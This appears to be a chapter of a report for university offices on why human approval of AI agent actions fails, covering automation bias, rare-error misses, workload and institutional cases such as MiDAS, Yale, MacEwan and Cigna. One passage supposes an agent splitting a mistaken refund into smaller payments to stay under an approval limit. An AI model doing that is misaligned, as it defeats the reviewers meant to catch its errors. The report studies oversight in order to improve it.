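A reviewer may read a student's letter and the refund calculation and still approve a $4,100 refund that an AI agent wrongly recommended. Researchers call this automation bias, a term that also covers missing errors the system failed to flag. It differs from approving prompts without reading them, because the reviewer has looked at the evidence and reached the wrong conclusion.

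At least three things make a reviewer more likely to agree with a wrong recommendation. She sees the agent's answer before forming her own, she has good reason to trust an agent that is nearly always right, and errors are so rare that she may go days without seeing one. These causes operate together in an office, but experiments can partly separate them. This is useful because a change that weakens one cause may not affect the others.

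### Seeing the answer first

Anchoring is the influence that the first figure people see has on their later judgement. If the screen wrongly shows 10 September as a student's withdrawal date, a reviewer who then opens her letter will find that date in it, because she mentions the day she began caring for her father. The letter will then seem to confirm the date on the screen. A reviewer who read the letter first and had to write down a date would be more likely to choose the correct one, 3 November.

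In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine radiologists each read 20 brain scans twice, once with software's suggestions and once without. Of the scans on which the software wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated 63.3% as unremarkable without the software but only 23.3% with it. The rate for moderately experienced readers fell from 60.0% to 46.7%, and the rate for very experienced readers did not change. Each percentage is based on only 30 readings.

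Reviewers can also miss a problem because the software didn't flag it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that when AI wrongly suggested there was no cancer, the median share of cancers that radiologists found fell from 71% to 39%. The radiologists also looked at the cancers less often and for less time. Similarly, if a student office's software highlighted doubtful fields in yellow, a reviewer would probably spend less time on a wrong date that had no highlight, and could miss it.

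Language models give reasons for their answers, and a plausible reason may make a wrong answer harder to reject. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial from 2025, gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose in 75 minutes. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The recommendations were sound for half the doctors, but the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six for the other half.

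Doctors given sound recommendations put the correct diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for doctors whose recommendations contained errors in three cases. If the errors affected only those three cases, accuracy on them fell by about 29 percentage points, about twice the overall drop. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of doctors in each group consulted the recommendations.

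The trial had no group working without ChatGPT, so it did not test whether flawed advice was worse than none. ChatGPT-4o is also an old model, although that matters less than usual because the researchers wrote the errors themselves. The training is the most useful detail for a university, because the doctors knew that language models make mistakes and had practised looking for them, but still did worse when the advice was wrong.

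### Trust in a system that is usually right

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each a BI-RADS category, a standard rating that helps doctors decide what to do next. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each one. To build trust, the researchers made its first ten suggestions correct, then made 12 of the remaining 40 wrong.

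| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was correct | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most experienced group averaged more than 15 years in the job, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), but even they got fewer than half the ratings right when the suggestion was wrong. Part of the gap in accuracy between correct and wrong suggestions must come from the correct ones helping, but the experiment had no unaided readings to show how much comes from the wrong ones doing harm. The design also can't separate trust from anchoring, since the radiologists saw every suggestion before deciding. The doctors' trial is closer to a test of anchoring alone, because half the flawed group's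 recommendations were wrong and the doctors had little chance to build trust in ChatGPT during the session. However, they may already have trusted it from earlier use.

It can be reasonable to trust a reliable system. Suppose the reviewer in the withdrawal example recalculates every action herself and makes a mistake in 2% of them, while the agent is seriously wrong in 0.4%. If their mistakes are unrelated, she will disagree with the agent about 48 times a week, and about 40 of those disagreements will be due to her own mistakes. After a month of this, she will reasonably start to assume that she is wrong whenever her figure differs from the agent's. That assumption will be right five times in six, but it will lead her to approve about eight serious errors a week.

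The overall error rate also hides where an agent is weak. Suppose 20 of the 400 weekly letters are ambiguous and the agent misreads four of them. Its error rate on ambiguous letters is 20%, so a reviewer who trusts it as much on these as on the other 380 trusts it far too much. Something similar happened in a study of pathologists, *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology*. In 19 reviews, both the AI and the pathologist working with it got the diagnosis wrong, and these errors came from only six difficult cases, such as slides with artefacts. The AI had given all six a low confidence score. In four of the six, pathologists had found the cancer when working without the AI.

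### Errors that almost never appear

People also miss rare things when no machine advises them. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images, a task similar to searching luggage for knives or mammograms for tumours. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

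One explanation is that people get used to answering "nothing there" and press the key before they can stop themselves. *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) tested this with 20 people searching for tools, half of whom could press a key to reverse their previous answer. Misses rose from 10% when tools were common to 31% when they were rare among people without that key, but only from 4% to 10% among those who had it, a change too small to distinguish from chance. Many of the volunteers had evidently seen the tool and answered too fast. A refund reviewer may likewise realise her mistake a second after pressing "approve", but she can correct it only if the payment has not yet gone out.

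Later experiments with realistic X-ray images of luggage found that letting people correct their mistakes did not remove the effect, so haste is only part of the explanation. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) suggests that people may also stop searching sooner, demand stronger evidence before calling something a target, or pay less attention to the features that would identify it. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes the misses mainly to drifting attention.

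*Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (Wolfe, 2016) describes a hospital experiment in which radiologists missed more cancers when cancers were rare. Fleck and Mitroff had earlier doubted that rarity would affect radiologists, who spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan instead of under three. In the experiment, radiologists first read 100 mammograms, half of which showed cancer. With the radiologists' consent, the researchers then slipped the same 100 into the hospital's normal workload over many months. This time the radiologists missed 30% of the cancers, more than double the rate in the first reading. False alarms fell slightly, which suggests that the radiologists had begun to demand stronger evidence.

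Screening finds cancer in 0.3% to 0.4% of women, which is close to the 0.4% of actions that are seriously wrong in the withdrawal example. If reviewers missed 30% of these serious errors, two or three would get through each week, or about 125 a year. The 30% figure is only a rough guide, because finding a date in a letter is a different task from finding a shadow in an image, and the researchers had chosen fairly subtle cancers. Reviewers may well miss more than 30%, because the radiologists in that experiment had no agent telling them that nothing was wrong.

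The reviewer's task is harder than the 0.4% error rate suggests, because the eight errors differ in kind. If the agent misreads a withdrawal date only once a week, that error appears in one of 2,000 actions, or 0.05%. APS's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a phone game in which players search luggage for 78 forbidden items. Players found 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Trained staff should do better than players, who have no duty to find anything, but the pattern still suggests that a reviewer can catch most of the common errors and miss most of the rare ones.

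Experts can also overlook something striking if it is not what they are looking for. Wolfe describes an experiment in which researchers put a picture of a gorilla in a set of chest scans. Only four of 24 radiologists searching for lung cancer reported it. A reviewer who is checking refund amounts could likewise overlook that the email attached to the case is addressed to another student. Finding one problem can also make people less likely to find another, so a reviewer might correct a misspelt name and then approve the wrong refund.

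### Officials, stereotypes and false fraud findings

Much of the evidence so far comes from medicine, where someone can usually establish later whether a scan was read correctly. Public officials often decide on weaker evidence, and they may be prejudiced against the people their decisions affect. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands that tested whether people defer more to an algorithm than to a human expert who gives the same advice.

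People did not defer more to advice from an AI than to advice from a person, though they may defer too much to both. This suggests that replacing the agent's name on the screen with a colleague's would make little difference, and that part of the problem comes from receiving any advice at all.

The second experiment, with 904 participants, also tested what Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice more readily when it matches a stereotype. Participants were more likely to follow a negative prediction about someone from an ethnic minority, whether it came from an algorithm or an expert. The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found no such pattern. It took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, many of them from immigrant families. Alon-Barkat and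 Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. The direct evidence for selective adherence therefore comes from the general sample and does not show that officials behave this way.

A university should still take the possibility seriously when software flags students as suspected fraudsters. If reviewers question a flag on a local applicant but accept one on an applicant from abroad, they add their own bias to the software's errors. The overall rate at which reviewers catch wrong flags would not reveal this bias.

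Michigan's unemployment agency provides a rare comparison of real decisions made with and without staff. From October 2013, its MiDAS software looked for discrepancies between what claimants and employers had reported, and treated many of them as fraud. It sometimes spread a worker's earnings evenly over a three-month period, so someone who had lost a job halfway through appeared to be earning while claiming benefits. The agency sent questionnaires to online accounts that many claimants no longer checked, and treated the lack of a reply as a reason to find against them. Penalties could reach four times the amount in dispute.

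Michigan later reviewed fraud findings from its MiDAS unemployment system. Charette (2018), in *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System*, reports that 85% of the 40,195 findings made by the software alone were wrong, as were 44% of another 22,589 in which staff had some involvement. The error rate was much lower with staff involvement, but staff still had some part in almost 10,000 false findings of fraud.

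The review does not show how many false accusations staff stopped, because it counted only those that went through. Suppose staff received the same mix as the software, with 85 false accusations in every 100, and confirmed all 15 true ones. If 44% of the accusations they confirmed were wrong, they must have let through about 12 false ones and stopped the other 73, or 86%. But the agency did not assign cases at random. If staff mostly handled cases in which the claimant had replied, they may have started with far fewer false accusations and stopped hardly any.

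Staff likely made these mistakes because they often had little evidence beyond the discrepancy the system had flagged. Someone who sees only the averaged earnings, and no reply from the claimant, cannot discover that the person had already lost the job. Rarity does not explain the mistakes, because false accusations were common.

### Child-welfare screeners who disagreed with the score

People do sometimes recognise a machine's mistakes. The best-known example comes from a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where screeners use a tool that scores each report's risk from 1 to 20 to help them decide which ones the county should investigate. For a time, a technical fault that the screeners did not know about fed wrong data into the tool, so some of the scores they saw were too high or too low.

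In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied call screeners at a county child-welfare hotline, where a risk-assessment tool sometimes displayed the wrong score. They calculated the correct scores and compared them with the screeners' decisions. Screeners were less likely to follow the tool when the displayed score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Their decisions had changed when the county introduced the tool, so they were not simply ignoring it.

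This is stronger evidence than a laboratory study in one respect, because the screeners were making real decisions about families. The study does not show that they caught most of the errors, and it cannot prove why they disagreed, though their working conditions suggest some plausible explanations.

A screener had information that the tool lacked, because she had spoken to the caller or read the report. She could also look up the family's history in county records, including much of the data behind the score. She had usually formed an impression before she saw the score, which weakens anchoring. She still had to decide what to do, because a score of 17 does not specify an action. The withdrawal reviewer, by contrast, typically starts with a finished proposal. Unless the office gives her the letter and the underlying records, everything she knows about the student comes from the agent whose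 work she is checking.

The screeners had also done the job before the tool arrived, so they knew what an ordinary case looked like without a score. A university that assigns its most experienced aid officers to review an agent will have the same advantage for the first few years.

More recent evidence from medicine is also encouraging. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports a randomised trial in which general cardiologists worked with AMIE, a medical language model from Google. The cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations, meaning invented or unsupported statements, in 6.5% of its responses. They usually identified these errors, and their assessments contained fewer errors overall with AMIE than without it. However, the 6.5% is the cardiologists' own count, so it excludes any hallucinations they missed. It is also about 16 times the error rate in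 the withdrawal example, and a higher rate gives reviewers more practice at spotting errors and more reason to look for them. The cardiologists often described the hallucinations as mild. In some, AMIE had only assumed the patient's sex, while in others it had added a finding that the heart scan report did not mention.

### When adding a person lowers accuracy

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The shortfall was 0.23 standard deviations, which statisticians usually regard as small. It was concentrated in tasks where people had to make a decision rather than create something such as a text or an image.

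When people were more accurate than the AI, the combination tended to beat both, but when the AI was more accurate, adding a person tended to make the result worse than leaving the AI alone. A plausible reason is that people who know the subject better than the software can tell which suggestions to reject, while those who know it less well overrule good suggestions along with bad ones. In an example of the second situation, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) found in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* that a language model working alone outscored doctors who had access to it.

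Human review can be worthwhile even when it lowers overall accuracy, because some mistakes do more harm than others. An agent that is right 99.6% of the time is probably more accurate than a tired member of staff, so the meta-analysis seems to give some reason not to review its work. But suppose the agent takes 2,000 actions a week, eight of them seriously wrong, and reviewers stop six of those eight but wrongly reject 1% of the correct actions. The office then has 22 wrong outcomes a week (two missed errors and 20 rejected good actions) instead of eight, and its accuracy falls from 99.6% to 98.9%. Most offices would accept this, because six students avoid serious harm while 20 wait a little longer.

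University offices should check how many errors their reviewers stop and how many correct actions they reject. If reviewers stopped only one serious error and rejected 20 correct actions, the office would be delaying 20 students to protect one. Most experiments in the meta-analysis tested people who received advice and then made the decision, and few resembled a queue in which nearly every proposal is right. Their main lesson for a university is that a reviewer improves results when she knows something the agent does not or can judge the case better. A junior colleague assigned to review because she has time to spare meets neither condition.

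### Loss of skill

A reviewer who starts with better judgement than the agent may not keep it. Evidence for this comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors use a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four centres in Poland that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths but still carried out some examinations without it.

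The researchers compared 1,443 of these unaided examinations from the three months before the AI arrived and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% afterwards, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). The doctors were experienced, so a loss within three months is surprising.

The study compared two periods and did not randomly assign doctors to use AI or go without it, so other changes could have contributed to the result, such as later patients having fewer adenomas or doctors being busier. Only 19 doctors took part. The detection rate is also an indirect measure of skill, because nobody knows how many adenomas were there to find. Even if the effect is real, it could reflect a habit, such as waiting for the software's highlight, that would disappear after a few weeks without AI.

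No comparable study of university staff seems to exist. Calculating a refund is different from watching a moving image, and someone who has done it for ten years will probably not forget the rules in three months. Staff turnover may be a greater risk. If the withdrawal office hires a reviewer two years after it starts using the agent, she may never have processed a withdrawal from start to finish, and most of what she knows about a normal refund will come from the agent's proposals.

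## How workload, spending limits and weak authority defeat approval

A reviewer who knows the aid rules, reads every letter and distrusts the agent can still let serious errors through because of how her office has arranged the work. Her manager may have given her more actions than anyone could check, or errors that fall below a spending limit may never reach her. She may also lack the authority to refuse an action her superiors want.

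### How long each action gets

The two reviewers have 60 hours a week between them, which gives them 108 seconds for each of the withdrawal agent's 2,000 actions, or 90 if they spend ten of those hours opening files and phoning students. If the office gave the agent five times as many cases without hiring anyone, the agent would propose 10,000 actions a week and the reviewers would have just under 22 seconds for each. Volunteers in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues took a median of 33 seconds with the most effective display and still approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests.

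The average understates the problem, because the simple actions use up time that the difficult ones need. Suppose the reviewers spend 20 seconds on each of the four simple actions in a case and the rest of their time on the refund. At 400 cases a week, the simple actions take about nine hours, which leaves nearly eight minutes for each refund. At 2,000 cases, they take 44 hours, which leaves 28 seconds. A fivefold rise in cases therefore cuts the time for each refund by a factor of about 16.

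At the same error rate, the number of seriously wrong actions would also rise, from eight a week to 40. Reviewers who caught 75% of them would let ten through each week instead of two. To keep the number at two, they would have to catch 95% while spending a fifth of the time on each action.

The reviewers could refuse to hurry, but at two minutes per action they would get through only 1,800 a week. The queue would then grow by 200 actions a week at the original volume and by 8,200 at the higher one. Keeping up with the higher volume would take 333 hours a week, or about 11 reviewers. A manager who raises the volume without hiring enough reviewers has in effect decided, without recording it in any policy, that most actions will go out late or unread.

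The University of Arizona's productivity figure implies that output per hour rose 32-fold in its email pilot. If so, an email that we assume once took half an hour now takes 56 seconds, including the time to read and edit the draft. UPCEA's counts imply roughly 714 emails a week, so a two-minute check of each would take the team about 24 hours a week. That would be light work for ten coaches but a heavy load for two, and UPCEA does not report how many there were. If one student in five wrote back, the coaches would also have about 140 conversations a week to fit into the same hours.

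### Yale: purchases kept below the limit

Offices defeated their own approval steps long before they had AI agents, and none of the three cases that follow involved one.

At the Yale School of Medicine, the finance director of the emergency medicine department could authorise purchases below $10,000 herself, but larger ones needed further approval. From 2013 or earlier, she ordered computer hardware, or had her staff order it, and shipped it to a business in another state that resold it and paid her. According to *Former Yale Med School Employee Pleads Guilty* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Connecticut), she split the purchases into orders below the limit and stated on internal forms that the hardware was for particular needs, such as named medical studies. *Former Yale Med School employee who stole 40 million dollars in electronics* (IRS, 2022) reports that Yale lost about $40.5 million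 and that she was sentenced to 109 months in prison.

If every order was below $10,000, she must have placed more than 4,050 of them, or about nine a week from the start of 2013 to her arrest in September 2021. New Haven Biz, citing the charging documents, also reports thousands of orders just under the limit. Whoever approved the department's larger purchases could have checked each one carefully and still seen none of these. The employees who placed orders for her would also have struggled to stop them, even if they suspected something, because they would have had to refuse an instruction from their own director.

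An agent could split a payment to stay under an approval limit without intending to deceive anyone. Suppose the withdrawal office sends refunds above $2,000 to a reviewer, and the finance system lists tuition, laboratory and housing charges separately. An agent that refunds one charge at a time could pay a mistaken $4,100 refund as $1,700, $1,300 and $1,100, and no reviewer would see any of it. Or the agent might attempt the full payment, receive an error message about the limit, and treat it as a technical problem to solve with smaller payments. A limit on single transactions is easy to defeat by accident unless the software also adds up its payments to each student over the past few weeks.

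### MacEwan: a correct form and a false fact

In August 2017, MacEwan University in Edmonton paid C$11.8 million to a fraudster posing as one of its suppliers, the construction company Clark Builders. *Edmonton university recovers bulk of money lost in phishing attack* (OHS Canada, 2018) reports that a series of emails persuaded three employees to change the bank details on file for the company. The university then made payments of $1.9 million, $22,000 and $9.9 million over nine days (Edmonton Journal, 2017). It discovered the fraud when the real company called to ask for its money. By April 2018 the university had recovered $10.92 million.

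The request was plausible because Clark Builders was working on a large new building for the university and so was owed money. But Newser's *School Gets Email Seeking $9M—and Sends It* reports that the email's supposed writer had not worked at the company for years. Adriano's *Edmonton university defrauded by online phishing scam* reports that staff did not contact the company to confirm the change. One phone call would probably have exposed the fraud. Nobody needed to break into the software, and Dean Bennett of The Canadian Press reported that a review had found the university's IT and financial systems secure.

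The employees approved a change that matched the email, without checking whether the email was true. Later checks were then unlikely to help, because the supplier's record already contained the fraudster's account. Someone who compared the $9.9 million payment with that record would have found the right company, a real debt and a matching account number. More approvers checking the same record add little protection. MacEwan's most useful new control was probably the requirement to verify every change by phone as well as by email, because a phone call can provide information that isn't on the form. MacEwan also required a supervisor, manager or director to review each change.

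The Auditor General of Alberta found in his *Report of the Auditor General* (2018) that the university had removed senior-level approvals from its process for changing supplier records. He found no evidence that management had told the board's audit committee or explained why the change was safe. He does not say that the removal caused the loss, and a senior manager who looked only at the form might have approved it too. Even so, a university can lose an approval step through a small change in procedure that nobody assesses.

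An agent could make the same kind of mistake with no fraudster involved. Suppose two students are called Maria Garcia, and one of them emails new bank details for her refund. The agent saves them to the other student's record and presents the change for approval with the email attached. The name and account number match, so the reviewer approves. The other student's refunds then go to the first student's account, and each one looks correct when a reviewer compares it with the record. An agent may make this mistake harder to spot than a human clerk would, because it can fill in every field neatly and attach a document to support each one. To catch the mistake, the reviewer needs information the agent didn't supply, such as the student number linked to the email account that sent the request.

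### Cigna: a signature every 1.2 seconds

In many US states, an insurer's doctor has to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at Cigna, one of the country's largest health insurers, had been signing these rejections in batches without opening the patients' files. Software picked out claims for tests and procedures that weren't on Cigna's list for the patient's diagnosis. "We literally click and submit," a former Cigna doctor said. Company documents showed that the doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

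At that speed, the 300,000 rejections took about 100 hours of doctors' time. Spending five minutes on each would have taken 25,000 hours, or the full-time work of about 78 doctors for those two months. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built the system, told ProPublica that reviewing each rejection by hand would mean hiring many more doctors. Cigna also sent its doctors a monthly scorecard of how quickly they had cleared these cases. One doctor rejected 121,000 claims in two months.

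Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It also said the reviews happen after treatment, so they do not stop anyone from receiving care. It declined to answer further questions. ProPublica relied on internal documents and former employees, several of them unnamed, and did not establish how many of the rejections were wrong.

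Some of the rejections that Cigna's doctors signed were wrong. Cigna refused to pay $350 for a patient's vitamin D test, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because the patient's records showed no earlier deficiency, which he could hardly have documented without a test. An outside doctor overturned the decision seven months after the test. In one document, Cigna estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal, so its doctors would rarely have learned that they had signed a bad rejection.

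A student office could start approving cases in bulk without planning to. The agent produces more cases, the queue grows, and someone adds a "select all" box to clear it before a deadline. The manager then starts tracking actions per reviewer because the software makes them easy to count. Suppose one reviewer clears 1,300 actions a week unread, while her colleague clears 700 and stops two of the roughly three serious errors among them. On a scorecard like Cigna's, the first reviewer would score nearly twice as high.

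### When refusing takes more work than approving

The University of Kent's *Is a Human in the Loop Enough?* points out that a system pushes reviewers towards approval if approving takes a click while rejecting takes several steps or a written justification.

Rejecting doubtful proposals takes up much of a conscientious reviewer's day. Suppose each rejection takes her five minutes, because she has to write a reason and send the case back. If she rejects the 20 most doubtful of her 200 proposals each day, she spends 100 minutes of a six-hour day on rejections and has 87 seconds for each of the others instead of 108. On average, fewer than one of the 200 is seriously wrong, so she spends nearly all of those 100 minutes on proposals that turn out to be fine. She will probably learn to reject only when she is certain, and something like a suspicious date in a letter is seldom enough for that.

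The Kent essay offers an argument but no data, and there seems to be little direct evidence about approval buttons. Cigna's history is suggestive, although it concerns a company's costs rather than one reviewer's clicks. Under the usual process, rejecting a claim could cost a few hundred dollars in staff time, so Cigna found it cheaper to pay small claims than to review them, but bulk sign-off made rejection cheap. In 2014, the company considered adding a nerve test to its list. Until then, it had paid every claim for the test without review. It estimated that it would reject more than 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million, and it added the test. Muney says the system targeted unneeded or even harmful care, but by ProPublica's account, the lower cost of rejection made it worthwhile to refuse these claims.

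People sometimes choose the option that takes more effort. Child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County resisted wrong scores even when that meant getting a supervisor's approval, presumably because what they knew about the family made the extra trouble seem worth taking. An office should still ask for reasons. A short list of common ones, with space for a note, would take a few seconds to fill in and give the agent most of the information it needs.

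A reviewer also has to be free to refuse. Kent warns that staff may have permission to disagree without the time, information or opportunity to do so properly. This is worse when a reviewer reports to the manager who bought the agent and promised savings from it, because each rejection counts against the manager's project as well as slowing the reviewer's own queue. She may have formal authority to reject and still feel that she would have to explain three rejections in a morning but not 200 approvals.

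### Who takes the blame

Ben Green of the University of Michigan's Ford School of Public Policy surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms, and concluded from the evidence that people cannot do the oversight these policies require. The Ford School (2025) quotes his remark to the Financial Times that overseers "are on a tight schedule" with many cases. Green argues that promising human review can itself do harm by creating a false sense of security. An agency can adopt a flawed system because a person will check it, and when the system does harm, the agency and the vendor can avoid responsibility by blaming that person. He would instead hold the institution responsible, requiring it to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its form of oversight works before adopting one.

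The anthropologist Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who is blamed when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. Just as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash, the operator protects the system and the organisation behind it by absorbing the blame. One of Elish's examples is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where much of the blame fell on operators who had confusing instruments.

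The usual defence of human approval is that a named decision-maker keeps someone answerable and preserves discretion. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, calls this logic "intuitive and politically reassuring" before questioning it. The defence has some force, because a student who loses $2,700 of her refund needs somebody who can explain the decision and change it. A person can also recognise that a student who stopped attending to look after her father had not yet withdrawn, even if the software's rule doesn't cover such a case.

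The MacEwan case comes close to what Elish describes. The university's spokesman attributed the loss to "human error" and noted that the three employees were not senior. The auditor later found that their managers had removed a senior approval from the process. But the university's own early assessment, as Global News reported, also found that the controls on changing bank details were inadequate and that the university had missed several opportunities to spot the fraud.

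Green's point about legitimacy fits Cigna better. A former executive said that some people at the company thought the system might fall into a legal grey zone, but that its lawyers approved it. Without a doctor's signature, Cigna would have been openly letting software reject claims on medical grounds in states that require a doctor's review. The signature made the software's rejection look like a doctor's decision. But Maryland's insurance regulator said that doctors who were "truly rubber-stamping" the software's output would find it difficult to comply with state law.

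The evidence supports naming a decision-maker more as a way to trace mistakes than to prevent them. Because Cigna recorded who signed each rejection, reporters could work out how many claims each doctor had handled. MacEwan's managers had stopped requiring a record of who approved each accounting entry, and the Auditor General of Alberta objected that such records are a fundamental control. At Yale, the person who authorised the purchases went to prison, but only after eight years of theft. The case for giving decision-makers discretion is weaker, because two Cigna doctors had the power to approve the vitamin D test and neither used it.

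Green's claim that people cannot oversee algorithms is too strong as a general rule, since the Allegheny screeners did resist some wrong scores, but it fairly describes an office that gives its reviewers 22 seconds per action. Blaming a reviewer makes much less sense if her manager took away the time, evidence and authority she needed to stop the error. If a wrong $4,100 refund goes out after the fivefold rise in volume, the log will contain the reviewer's name and the time she spent on it. It should also include the length of the queue that day and the name of the manager who set the volume, because he had more power than she did to prevent the mistake.

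## Reducing the number of approvals with tiers, automatic checks and undo

A university office that can't hire more reviewers can send fewer actions to the reviewers it has. It can grade actions by severity and ask people to approve only the serious ones, have software check the rest, let staff write rules that settle common cases in advance, or make mistakes so easy to reverse that some actions need no approval. With each of these methods, some errors never reach a person. The methods help only if reviewers get better at stopping the errors they still see, or if something else stops the others.

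### Grading alerts by severity

Hospitals have long experience with tiering drug-interaction alerts, because doctors override so many of them. *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared two academic hospitals whose prescribing software used the same service to detect interactions. One hospital's software handled alerts differently by severity and blocked orders that triggered the most severe ones, while the other's treated all alerts alike. Across 71,350 alerts in one year, prescribers complied with 29% at the hospital with tiers and 10% at the other. For the most severe alerts, compliance was 100% at the hospital with tiers and 34% at the other.

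The 100% compliance doesn't show that prescribers paid attention to the alerts, because the software gave them no way to keep both drugs. The moderately severe alerts are more informative, since prescribers at both hospitals could override them. Prescribers complied with 29% of these alerts at the hospital with tiered alerts and 10% at the other. But the two hospitals may differ in many other ways, and a compliance rate doesn't show whether complying was right.

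When Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston moved its outpatient software to a commercial system in 2015, it lost the strong distinctions between tiers of drug interaction alerts (Wright, Aaron and colleagues, 2018, *Reduced Effectiveness of Interruptive Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts*). The old software blocked the worst combinations, required a reason for overriding alerts in the middle tier, and showed the mildest as a line of text that needed no response. The new software interrupted doctors for all three tiers and distinguished them only by colour, icon and label. It also showed the alerts together at signing, when doctors had already done most of the work, and let them dismiss all the alerts with one click.

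Acceptance of the most severe alerts fell from 100% to 8.4%, and acceptance of middle-grade alerts fell from 29.3% to 7.5%. The new system also raised many more alerts, about 11 per 100 prescriptions instead of two, and some of the extra ones were surely unimportant. The extra alerts can't fully explain the fall, because acceptance also fell for pairs of drugs that triggered alerts in both systems. For an antidepressant and a stomach medicine that both systems put in the middle grade, it fell from 29.6% to 8.9%.

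The hospital then hid the mildest alerts, which halved the interruptions. Acceptance of the most severe alerts rose only from 9.1% to 12.7%. Wright and colleagues conclude that the timing of the alerts, the weak distinction between severity grades and the way doctors dismiss alerts probably matter more than the number of alerts. They also suggest that doctors who have stopped trusting a system may not start again because it interrupts them less.

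Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center in Baltimore had a similarly disappointing result when it switched off all its intermediate-severity drug-interaction alerts. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) counted only orders that raised a single alert, and found that drug-interaction alerts fell from 19,217 in five months to 4,461 in the next five. The share of alerts that led prescribers to withdraw the order rose from 2.1% to 3.9%, but the number of withdrawn orders fell from 398 to 175. Some of the lost withdrawals may have been unnecessary, and the study did not measure harm to patients, but an office that tracked only the percentage would not notice the drop.

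Tiers also fail when the top tier contains too many false alarms. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* reports that prescribers at a large teaching hospital overrode 88.2% of 38,409 alerts that the software classed as very severe. One combination of two blood thinners produced almost half of them. Pharmacists who reviewed overrides made a recommendation in only 3.2% of cases. Correcting the rule for that one combination could have helped the hospital more than redesigning its warnings.

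In a student office, an action's risk grade has to determine how the action is handled, because just labelling risky refunds in red would probably achieve little. For example, a logged email might appear only in a weekly report, a refund might wait for approval, and the agent might be unable to change bank details.

### Blocking an action outright

In 2006 and 2007, Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania tested a near-absolute block on ordering warfarin, a blood thinner, together with an antibiotic that makes bleeding more likely in patients taking warfarin. They randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians to a new alert or to existing practice, in which a pharmacist intervened, and published the results in 2010. According to Penn Medicine, the university's health system, the software refused the order unless the clinician certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that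 the patient needed both drugs.

Strom's team counted an alert as successful if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. In the group with the block, 111 of 194 alerts succeeded (57.2%), compared with 20 of 148 in the group without it (13.5%). But four patients in the group with the block received urgently needed treatment late, two of them warfarin and two the antibiotic. Penn Medicine said none of them was harmed, but the university's ethics board stopped the trial after six months. The board had at first refused to allow the study because it thought the block was so obviously effective that withholding it from anyone would be unethical.

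There were four delays in 194 blocks, about one in 49, even though the system had a way around the block. A university that refuses all refunds to newly changed bank accounts would stop many diverted payments, but it would also delay a student who has closed her old account to move home and needs the money for the journey. Whoever sets such a block should name a person who can lift it the same day, and should count how many students it delays.

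### One reader or two

An office can also give riskier cases more review. Screening programmes in Sweden normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. In the Swedish MASAI trial, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9 and two read those scoring 10, as *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* describes. About 90% went to a single reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, and the radiologists' reading work fell by 44.3%. That is close to the 45% reduction expected if 100 mammograms need about 110 readings instead of 200.

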